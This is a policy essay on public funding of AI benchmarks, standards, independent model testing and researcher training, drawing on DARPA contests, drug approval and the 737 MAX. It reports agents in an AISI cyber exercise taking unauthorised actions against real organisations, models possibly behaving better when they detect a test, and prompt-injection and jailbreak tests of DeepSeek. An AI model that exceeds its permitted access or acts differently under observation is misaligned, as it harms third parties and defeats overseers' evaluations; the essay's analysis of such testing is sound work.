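WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the person said. If someone asks for "flights to Boston on Friday" and the system writes "flights to Austin Friday", the transcript has one wrong word and one missing word out of five, an error rate of 40%.

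Companies and foreign universities could enter without DARPA funding, and many did because they valued a good result. A weak team could learn the winner's method at the meeting and copy it before the next round. DARPA's managers also got a number they could show to anyone who doubted the research was making progress.

The translation contests, which NIST ran from the early 2000s, worked in much the same way, using the BLEU score described earlier. In 2005 Google entered for the first time and won in both Arabic and Chinese. Its Arabic system scored 51, while a system using the older approach of hand-written rules scored 11. The result helped convince researchers that large amounts of text mattered more than rules.

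A single score also steers a field towards whatever the score rewards. Word error rate counts a missing "on" and the mistaking of Boston for Austin as one error each, though only the second would send a traveller to the wrong city. BLEU has a similar weakness. In the same 2005 contest, the Arabic entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. People who knew no Arabic had edited that entry into better English, which BLEU barely rewarded.

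The contests may also have discouraged new ideas. In 1996 Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that speech researchers were rejecting promising methods because they initially raised error rates. The three had a stake in the argument, since they worked on neural networks when most teams used hidden Markov models. But neural networks eventually became the dominant method, so their complaint has held up well.

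It is hard to say how much of the progress the contests caused, because computers became much faster in the same years. The best estimate is for a related NIST contest for search engines, which began in 1992. A 2010 study by RTI put its benefits at $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar that NIST and its partners had spent. NIST commissioned this study, as it did the one on insulating materials, and both relied on what users said they had saved.

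### What goes wrong with today's AI tests

Governments now make few of the tests that AI companies report. University researchers made MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Non-profits and companies make many of the newer tests. Most of these benchmarks use shared data and a single score, as the DARPA contests did, but lack the contests' safeguards.

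| | DARPA and NIST contests | Most public AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | New for each round | The same for years, often online |
| Who runs the test | NIST scores every entry | Often the company that made the model |
| Attempts | One main entry per team | As many as the company likes |
| Results | All teams see all the scores | The company chooses which to publish |

If questions and answers are online, a model may have seen them in training. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about as well on both. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the most popular version of SWE-bench. It had found that leading models could reproduce some of the answers from memory and that many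 of the problems they still failed had faulty tests.

Another problem is that scores reach the ceiling. In 2020 the best model got 44% on MMLU, and within four years the leaders were near 90%. A later check found mistakes in about 6.5% of the questions, so a perfect model would disagree with the answer key on some of them. Near the top, the remaining differences may reflect errors in the test or plain luck. The 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is roughly

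±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A widely used science test has 198 questions. For a model that scores 90%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so we can't tell from scores of 89% and 92% which of two models is better. With 2,000 questions, the margin would be 1.3 points.

Companies that test their own products can also choose the most flattering result. Before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, Meta privately tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Shivalika Singh and colleagues. Even if 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the true value. Sometimes a company also pays for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who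 wrote the problems didn't know this.

Each of these problems has a known solution. A public body could write new questions every year, keep the answers private, run every model with the same settings and publish all the scores. Keeping the questions secret is harder than it was for speech tests, because anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send it the questions. NIST's old method of using each test only once would solve that, but someone would have to write a new test each time.

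### AI standards in the United States and Europe

In the United States, this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI also tests models itself. In early 2026, NIST published CAISI's draft guide to benchmarking language models, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the uncertainty in the results. The guide is voluntary and doesn't provide a common benchmark.

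In February 2026 CAISI also began an initiative on standards for AI agents. CAISI wants industry to lead the writing of standards, supports open protocols that developer communities maintain, and researches how to identify agents and keep them secure. This approach is closer to the IETF's than to GOSIP's. Companies had already started without CAISI's initiative. In 2024 Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to outside software, which competitors including OpenAI and Google adopted. Anthropic handed it to a foundation in December 2025.

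European standards have more legal force. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has accepted one of their standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law.

The Commission asked for these standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip a final vote on some of them, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the postponement has since become law. An international standard for managing AI had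 existed since 2023, but the Commission's researchers judged it insufficient because it mainly covers risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act is about risks to people.

National standards bodies send experts to write the European drafts, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, calculated in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Those members know the technology, but they have an interest in favoring requirements that their employers already meet. A small grant for the travel and time of university and consumer experts would make the committee more balanced.

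None of this covers frontier models directly. For those models, the EU relies on a code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

### HAWK and the public contest for digital signatures

Computer security has a different kind of public contest, in which entrants try to break each other's designs. NIST is looking for new digital signature schemes that will stay secure against quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. Cryptographers publish their candidates, and anyone may attack them. In May 2026, nine candidates advanced to a third round after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). One was HAWK, from an international team that included Léo Ducas of Leiden University and CWI, the Dutch national institute for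 mathematics and computer science.

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. HAWK disguises a simple lattice, and a forger has to work out how. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), also at CWI, showed in *HAWK* that this would be much easier for a forger who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice, a way of moving it exactly onto itself. The problem would then have half as many dimensions. But nobody knew how to find such a symmetry, so HAWK appeared safe (The Hacker News, 2026).

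Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, found a way. It worked for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, mostly helped it organise the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the crucial idea as impractical before another made it work.

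The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits. Forging a signature at a strength of b bits takes about 2ᵇ steps, so a fall from 128 bits to 64 would divide the work by 2⁶⁴. For a small version that the designers had set as a challenge, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and Anthropic's program recovered the key. The versions intended for use are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain the lost security, which would reduce its main attraction, efficiency.

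Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum's newsletter (2026). According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard, and the attack used only well-known tools but applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before.

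In one sense the contest worked, because NIST set out to find weak designs before anyone relied on them. It has rejected others late in the process, including one that researchers broke in an hour on a laptop. Public research also supplied most of the attack. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Van Gent thinks he and Pulles were one modest step short of it, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. The weakness might therefore have come out soon anyway, although an attack is easier to find once you know that one exists.

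In two years of review, experts missed a flaw that a non-specialist found in a week with the right model. At the same price per candidate, examining all nine would have cost NIST $900,000, but it would have needed Anthropic's permission because the model wasn't on sale. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a design is safe, and a later model may find a flaw that the current one missed.

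HAWK was also easy to check, since anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered the key. In the same project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. That attack is far too slow to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If models produce many results like this, NIST will need more people to check them, and the public will pay for those people even when a company pays for the discovery.

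### Which standards and tests could carry over to AI

Standards and common measurements easily meet the cost condition. The IETF's secretariat and NIST's tests of insulating materials each cost the government less than $1 million a year. Replacing a hidden test of 1,000 expert questions every year would cost $1 million a year at an invented price of $1,000 per question. Testing agents on tasks that take days costs more, but still far less than training a frontier model.

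Companies already pay for standards and tests that help them sell products. They fund protocols that let their products connect because customers want them, and they fund MLPerf, a common test of how fast chips run AI, because each chip maker hopes to win buyers with its results. They have much less reason to pay for a test that might show their models are unsafe, or for one that prevents them from reporting only their best score. Public money would therefore do more good in measurement than in protocols.

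NIST has good access to models already on the market, which it can test as a customer if the company's terms allow it. It has poor access to unreleased models, and HAWK is a reason to worry about that. A standards body that can't use the strongest model may approve a design that the model's owner already knows how to break.

Companies won't necessarily adopt a standard, as GOSIP's managers discovered. Companies entered the DARPA contests because other researchers respected the results, and European companies will follow standards that protect them from fines. A voluntary American guide doesn't yet have that respect or offer that protection. A yearly contest with new questions might earn researchers' respect, particularly if large buyers, including the government, asked for the scores.

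A European standard that takes more than three years to write is too slow to be useful for specifying how to test a particular kind of model. It can still cover things that change slowly, such as how to keep records or report a margin of error. Tests have to change faster, and NIST's speech contests used a new test almost every year.

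## Independent testing of products

An agreed way of measuring a product helps buyers only if somebody they trust takes the measurements. Independent testing, by a body that neither makes nor sells the product, can provide that trust. Governments do it, or pay for it, in three ways:

- They review the maker's evidence. The maker runs the tests, and a public body decides what they must show and checks the results.
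- They run their own tests on a product they have bought or borrowed.
- They pay for comparisons between rival products that no maker wants to fund.

Car safety is a simple case of a government running its own tests. Since the late 1970s, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has crashed new cars with dummies inside into a barrier and published the results. It buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially strengthened one. Reviewing a manufacturer's own evidence instead costs the public less, because the manufacturer pays for the tests, but the reviewer then depends on what the manufacturer chose to measure and report.

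### Drug approval

The FDA limits that problem by setting the rules before the tests begin. American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe since 1938, and that it works since 1962. The process has four main steps:

1. The company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for human trials. It may start unless the FDA objects within 30 days.
2. Before the large phase 3 trials, the company and the FDA usually discuss what the trials will measure and what would count as success.
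3. The company runs the trials at its own expense and submits the data on individual patients as well as its own summary.
4. FDA doctors and statisticians check the analysis, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites. The target for a standard review is ten months.

The company also pays the FDA a fee of more than $4 million. It accepts all this because it can't sell the drug otherwise.

The 1962 law also made the FDA review drugs it had approved on safety alone. By 1984, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, the agency had reviewed most of 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them (31%) ineffective. Many had never had a good trial, so the figure partly measures missing evidence. But companies had sold these products for years without running one, and it seems unlikely that they would have done so voluntarily.

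A company can often win FDA approval by showing that its drug works better than a placebo, without comparing it with the best existing treatment.

### ALLHAT, a comparison that no company wanted

By the early 1990s, American doctors were prescribing newer drugs for high blood pressure in place of diuretics, which had been around for decades and cost a few cents a day. Nobody knew whether the newer drugs prevented more heart attacks. The makers of the newer drugs could lose sales if they paid for a comparison, and the makers of diuretics could never have earned back the cost.

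The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, therefore organised ALLHAT (the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial), which ran from 1994 to 2002 and enrolled 42,418 patients at 623 clinics. It randomly assigned each patient to the diuretic chlorthalidone or to one of three newer drugs. The trial cost about $130 million, or roughly $3,100 per patient. Most of the money was public, but Pfizer, which sold two of the newer drugs, contributed some.

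The institute stopped the test of one newer drug, doxazosin, in 2000, because patients taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on the diuretic. The investigators published the main results for the other three in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2002:

| Share of patients affected within six years | Chlorthalidone (old) | Amlodipine | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
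| Heart attack or death from coronary heart disease | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% |

The old drug, a diuretic, was as good as the newer ones at preventing heart attacks and better at preventing heart failure. If a newer drug cost $1 a day more (an invented figure), the trial would have paid for itself once about 356,000 patients had taken the diuretic instead for a year, a small fraction of the tens of millions of Americans with high blood pressure.

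Prescriptions for diuretics rose only modestly after ALLHAT. Companies went on promoting newer drugs, and some specialists disputed the result. They noted that patients on lisinopril had slightly higher blood pressure during the trial, partly because of the trial's rules about adding a second drug, and that more patients on the diuretic developed diabetes. The trial had also taken eight years, and by then doctors had other new drugs to choose from. Companies would not have investigated the question themselves, but no one was required to act on ALLHAT's findings.

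### The Boeing 737 MAX

A reviewer can also come to rely too much on the company it reviews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. For the 737 MAX, the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees did such work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

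Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing gave the software about four times as much control over the tail as it had originally told the FAA. An international team of regulators later found that the FAA had received only fragments of the information it needed to judge the system.

According to a House committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test and didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees in this role said they felt undue pressure.

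The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The FAA failed twice, first by not learning about the danger and then by not acting on its own estimate. American airlines became extremely safe under the same system of delegation, but an agency that delegates still needs enough experts of its own to notice when a company leaves something out.

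### Public testers of AI in Britain, the United States and Europe

Companies can release an AI model without the kind of government approval that the FDA requires for drugs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, comes closest to having the staff to run such an approval process. AISI tests models before and after release, and has priority use of public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion. Companies sometimes let it switch off their safety filters so that it can measure everything a model can do.

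The American equivalent is CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISSI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

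Estimates of CAISI's annual budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan, for a total of $15 million, about a sixth of the British figure.

The EU's AI Office is a regulator, and its powers have been much stronger since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers escalate. The office can demand documents from a company. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts and the source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson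 Sonsini (2026).

The office has few people to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the numbers that the Commission gave the European Parliament. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which planned to spend about €9 million on contractors to help assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

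| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third as many as AISI | Over 140, including over 40 in AI safety |
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million to $15 million a year | About €9 million for outside help, besides its own staff |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal reach disputed |
| Power after a bad result | Advice only | Advice only | Orders and fines |

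### After a bad result

AISI's advice seems to reach companies. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies choose what goes into these documents, so the record is imperfect, but it shows that AISI found problems the companies thought worth reporting.

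The US government has restricted access to AI models without publishing a test result. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

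The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House has shared the framework's details only with participating companies (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

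Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse the model. But a drug company knows what its trials must show, and outsiders can read the FDA's reasons for approving the drug. If both the rules and the results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a ban or an approval followed from the evidence.

Europe has the clearest procedure but hasn't yet completed a case. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about tests in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happens inside a company during testing.

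### A published evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which NIST published in September 2025, is a good example of what a small public body can do. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the company's model parameters, and CAISI could run the models on its own servers.

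CAISI tested whether an agent working for a user would obey malicious instructions that someone else had planted in the material it was working with. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents using the American models. CAISI also made openly harmful requests using a common method of getting around safety training. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

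A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size depends on the method CAISI chose. The choice of models is a bigger concern, because the administration had told CAISI to examine Chinese models and American companies had good reason to welcome the result. A comparison that made American companies look bad would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

The Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The office answers to Congress, so it may find it easier to publish such results than CAISI, whose officials the president can dismiss. The White House removed one head of CAISI after four days, and his replacement resigned within months.

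### When the test itself is dangerous

In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached real systems outside the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July cybersecurity exercise of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

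AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters to find out the most the models could do. Evaluators had often worked this way, and AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs, but AISI's general security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, and staff then stopped it within about an hour.

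The repairs give some idea of what careful testing involves. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access. It is adding live monitoring, and it is adding checks that each task can be solved, after a mistake made some look impossible. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and plans to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, review the incident. This work takes staff time, which a budget based only on the price of running a model would leave out. A small agency that can't afford these precautions shouldn't run the most dangerous tests.

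### What a test costs

Even with these precautions, testing is much cheaper than training, because the company has already paid to build the model. AISI's yearly budget is almost $90 million, a little over 1% of the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus.

The number of runs depends mostly on how rare the problem is. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs about

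n = 3 / p

runs. A fault that appears once in 100 runs takes about 300 runs to find, and one that appears once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If each run costs $100 (an invented price), these searches cost $30,000 and $3 million. If the task takes an agent days and costs $1,000 a run, the second search costs $30 million, which is three times CAISI's yearly appropriation. Public bodies can therefore afford to look for common faults, but they need help from the company, or clues about where to look, to find rare ones.

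Skilled staff are harder to pay for. The general pay scale for American civil servants ends just below $200,000 a year, while experienced AI researchers can earn several times that at a company. Some still choose public service, and AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI also has respected researchers, but repeated changes of leadership make it a riskier place to work.

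Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would be slightly more than AISI gets. A separate bill would authorise $20 million.

### Models that behave differently outside the test

Products can do well in a test and badly in use. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Most of the first cars tested did badly, and manufacturers redesigned them. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger's side too.

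AI companies could similarly improve their models on known tests without fixing other weaknesses. Changing the test without warning, as the institute did, would work for AI too. Testers can also examine a model with its filters off, to see what it could do if the filters failed, and with them on, as the public uses it. They still need reports from users after release. The AI Office has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

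A harder problem is that an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars used software that reduced pollution when it detected an official laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Testers may also be unable to tell what a model believed. In its report on the July incident, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test. If a newer model behaves better in the same test, it could be safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

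Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on real tasks, and compare the results with records of how the model behaves in use. With enough access, they can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, and check whether suppressing those signs changes its behaviour. None of these methods is reliable enough yet to prove a model safe. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that misbehaves even when it may suspect a test has a real problem.

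### Private evaluators

Governments may not need to do the testing themselves. Insurers paid for the crash tests because safer cars meant fewer claims, and a non-profit paid for the exhaust study. METR and other private groups already test AI models. They can pay higher salaries than a government and don't stop publishing when an administration changes.

Their main weakness is that they depend on the companies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid the private auditor who measured its pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met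 the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

So private evaluators can do honest work if the company doesn't choose them or control their pay. A government could run such a fund for AI without testing anything itself. According to Transformer, a draft bill in Congress would have CAISI license private organisations to audit models. The AI Office has begun work on rules for evaluators' independence and qualifications. The government would still have to do some tests, such as those that depend on secret knowledge of nuclear weapons, and it would need enough experts to check the auditors' work. The FAA had the legal power to check Boeing's work but too few people to do it.

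### How testing meets the five conditions

Independent testing is more affordable than most other roles for public research, but governments would need to pay for security and skilled staff as well as computing. Companies also have little incentive to do all the testing that is needed. They test their own models, partly to protect their reputations, but none gains from a comparison that might rank it last or a finding that delays its own release.

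Access is again weakest for unreleased models, where British and American testers depend on the companies' goodwill. Testers may be more lenient with a company that can withdraw their access, even if nobody intends it. The EU can compel access to models on its market, but its power over internal models is uncertain because of the dispute over research. This matters because the 2026 incidents happened during internal tests.

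Whether people act on a test's findings depends on what a bad result leads to. Drug companies take the FDA's findings seriously because they can't sell a drug without its approval, while doctors could ignore ALLHAT. AISI's findings have had some effect without any legal force, probably because companies want to fix weaknesses that criminals might exploit. Companies may be less willing to act on a finding that would cost them months of sales. Requiring them to respond publicly to each serious finding before releasing a model would be a modest step towards the FDA's model of regulation.

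Timing is difficult because companies release new models every few months. The American framework allows up to 30 days, about a tenth of the FDA's standard review. A trial as long as ALLHAT would finish too late to be useful. Testers can save time by setting up secure computers, finishing their tests and collecting results from older models for comparison before a new model arrives. They could save more if companies gave them early versions during training, when a serious fault is also cheaper to fix.

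## Training people whom industry hires

Public testers and AI companies compete for the same researchers, many of whom trained at universities on government grants. The training was a by-product of the research those grants funded. A professor who wins a grant usually spends much of it on graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate), who learn to do research by running the experiments. Of about 18,000 people on research grants studied in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023), 43% were graduate students, postdocs or research scientists and 16% were faculty.

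### Why companies pay for too little training

The economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful to only one. Suppose a company spends $200,000 teaching someone to design good experiments, and that person then produces $60,000 more a year for any employer. Even if the company kept the whole $60,000, it would need more than three years to recover its money. But a rival that paid for no training can immediately offer the worker most of the $60,000, and the company then loses money on the training whether it matches the offer or lets the worker go.

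Becker concluded that workers would pay for general training themselves, mainly by accepting low wages while they learned. Doctoral students do this to some extent, since most could earn more in industry. But few people can borrow against a research career that may not work out, and a researcher's salary doesn't reflect the benefits of their work to everyone else, so fewer people would train without public money. Companies do pay for some general training, such as internships, partly because it lets them try people out before hiring them.

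### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Trained people also carry knowledge that papers leave out. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. AI researchers similarly learn from failed training runs that nobody writes up. Leading companies now publish less, so more of their knowledge spreads only when staff change jobs.

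Chip design shows how quickly a skill can spread once someone finds a way to teach it. In the late 1970s Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway, a Xerox researcher visiting MIT, taught courses in designing complex chips and wrote a textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. They expressed the design rules as multiples of a single length, so students could design a chip without knowing the details of each factory's process. *MPWs*, an article on AnySilicon by MOSIS, the service that made students' chips, reports that more than 100 universities were using the book by 1983. No chip maker had a reason to train its rivals' designers on that scale. This is only partly an example of public research, because Conway worked for a company, and the number of universities doesn't show how many good designers they produced.

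### Following grant-funded PhDs into jobs

In *Wrapping it up in a person*, Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues (2015) used payroll records of everyone paid from research grants at eight large public universities in the Midwest to find out where those people went next. The researchers matched the records to Census Bureau data on employers and earnings, and identified 3,197 people who had earned doctorates between 2009 and 2011 and then moved to another employer.

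A year after they left, 57.1% worked in academia, 38.7% in industry and 4.1% in government. Of those in industry, 44% worked for companies that do R&D, compared with 13% of all American workers in industry. The shares in drug making, semiconductors and computer systems design were between 4 and 19 times the national average. About half worked at sites where average pay was over $100,000, compared with 8% of the workforce. Only about one in five stayed in the state where they trained, so a state that paid for the training would lose much of the benefit to the rest of the country.

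These figures show that companies hire people who trained on grants, but not that the grants made those people more useful. People who finish a doctorate would probably do better than the average worker anyway, and Zolas and colleagues call their results descriptive. The share in industry is likely to rise, because many of those in academia were probably postdocs.

### What happened when federal grants were cut

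In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Babina and colleagues examined whether private money is a good replacement.

They found 61 federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. A temporary cut is more likely to come from budget politics than from a field running out of ideas. Using data from 22 universities for 2001 to 2017, they compared about 1,300 people who had relied on these programmes with 16,700 who had relied on programmes without such a cut.

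| Outcome | Change after a cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | Down about 80% |
| Chance of working at a university | Down about 30% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Number of publications (biomedical only) | Down about 15% |

Private funders replaced some of the money, but on different terms. Corporate contracts usually give the sponsor broad rights over the results, whereas researchers with federal grants are generally free to publish their findings or use them to start a company. The extra patents received fewer citations, and companies owned more of them.

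The direction of the start-up result is more believable than its size. Only 0.23% of the people in the data worked at a brand-new high-tech company in a given year, so a group of 1,300 would normally include about three. The effect was clearest for graduate students and postdocs, but even for them the 95% range barely includes no effect.

The cuts had no consistent effect on whether people joined older companies, so a government that cuts grants can't assume that researchers who lose funding will continue their work at such companies. However, the study covers brief cuts, and a permanent cut might also discourage people from starting a doctorate.

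### Where new AI PhDs go

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, warn of a "flight to industry". They report that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022.

By 2024, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry had fallen to 63% in the United States and Canada, with 32% going into academia, according to Stanford HAI. Industry hired about as many new AI PhDs as before (280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024), but the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI considers this evidence against a "brain drain" from universities.

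It may be too early to say that. Some of the academic jobs are probably postdocs, which last only a few years, and graduates may have taken them because technology companies were hiring less. *Doctoral Programs*, part of the Computing Research Association's annual survey of university departments, has more recent figures, though they cover all computing PhDs, not just those in AI. Industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025.

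Figures for new graduates also leave out the professors who move to industry. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Companies that hire the teachers as well as the students reduce the supply of people they will want to hire later, but no single company has much reason to hire fewer professors.

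Pay explains much of the movement to industry. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a 24-year-old who had left his doctorate about $250 million over four years. One year of that would pay about 1,000 first-year postdocs at the NIH's standard rate. Such offers are extremely rare, but universities can't match ordinary industry salaries either. Larger grants would partly just raise researchers' pay, as Goolsbee found.

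### Grants, fellowships and visas since 2025

Universities are admitting fewer doctoral students in computing even though more people are applying. Among the 63 departments that CRA follows over time, doctoral applications from abroad rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and those from within the United States rose by 44%. Yet the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025. Universities awarded a record number of doctorates that year, so companies won't notice the smaller intake until around 2030.

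Tighter funding is one likely cause. The NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025 even though its total funding held steady, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. It also awarded about 1,500 graduate fellowships in 2025, down from about 2,000 the year before.

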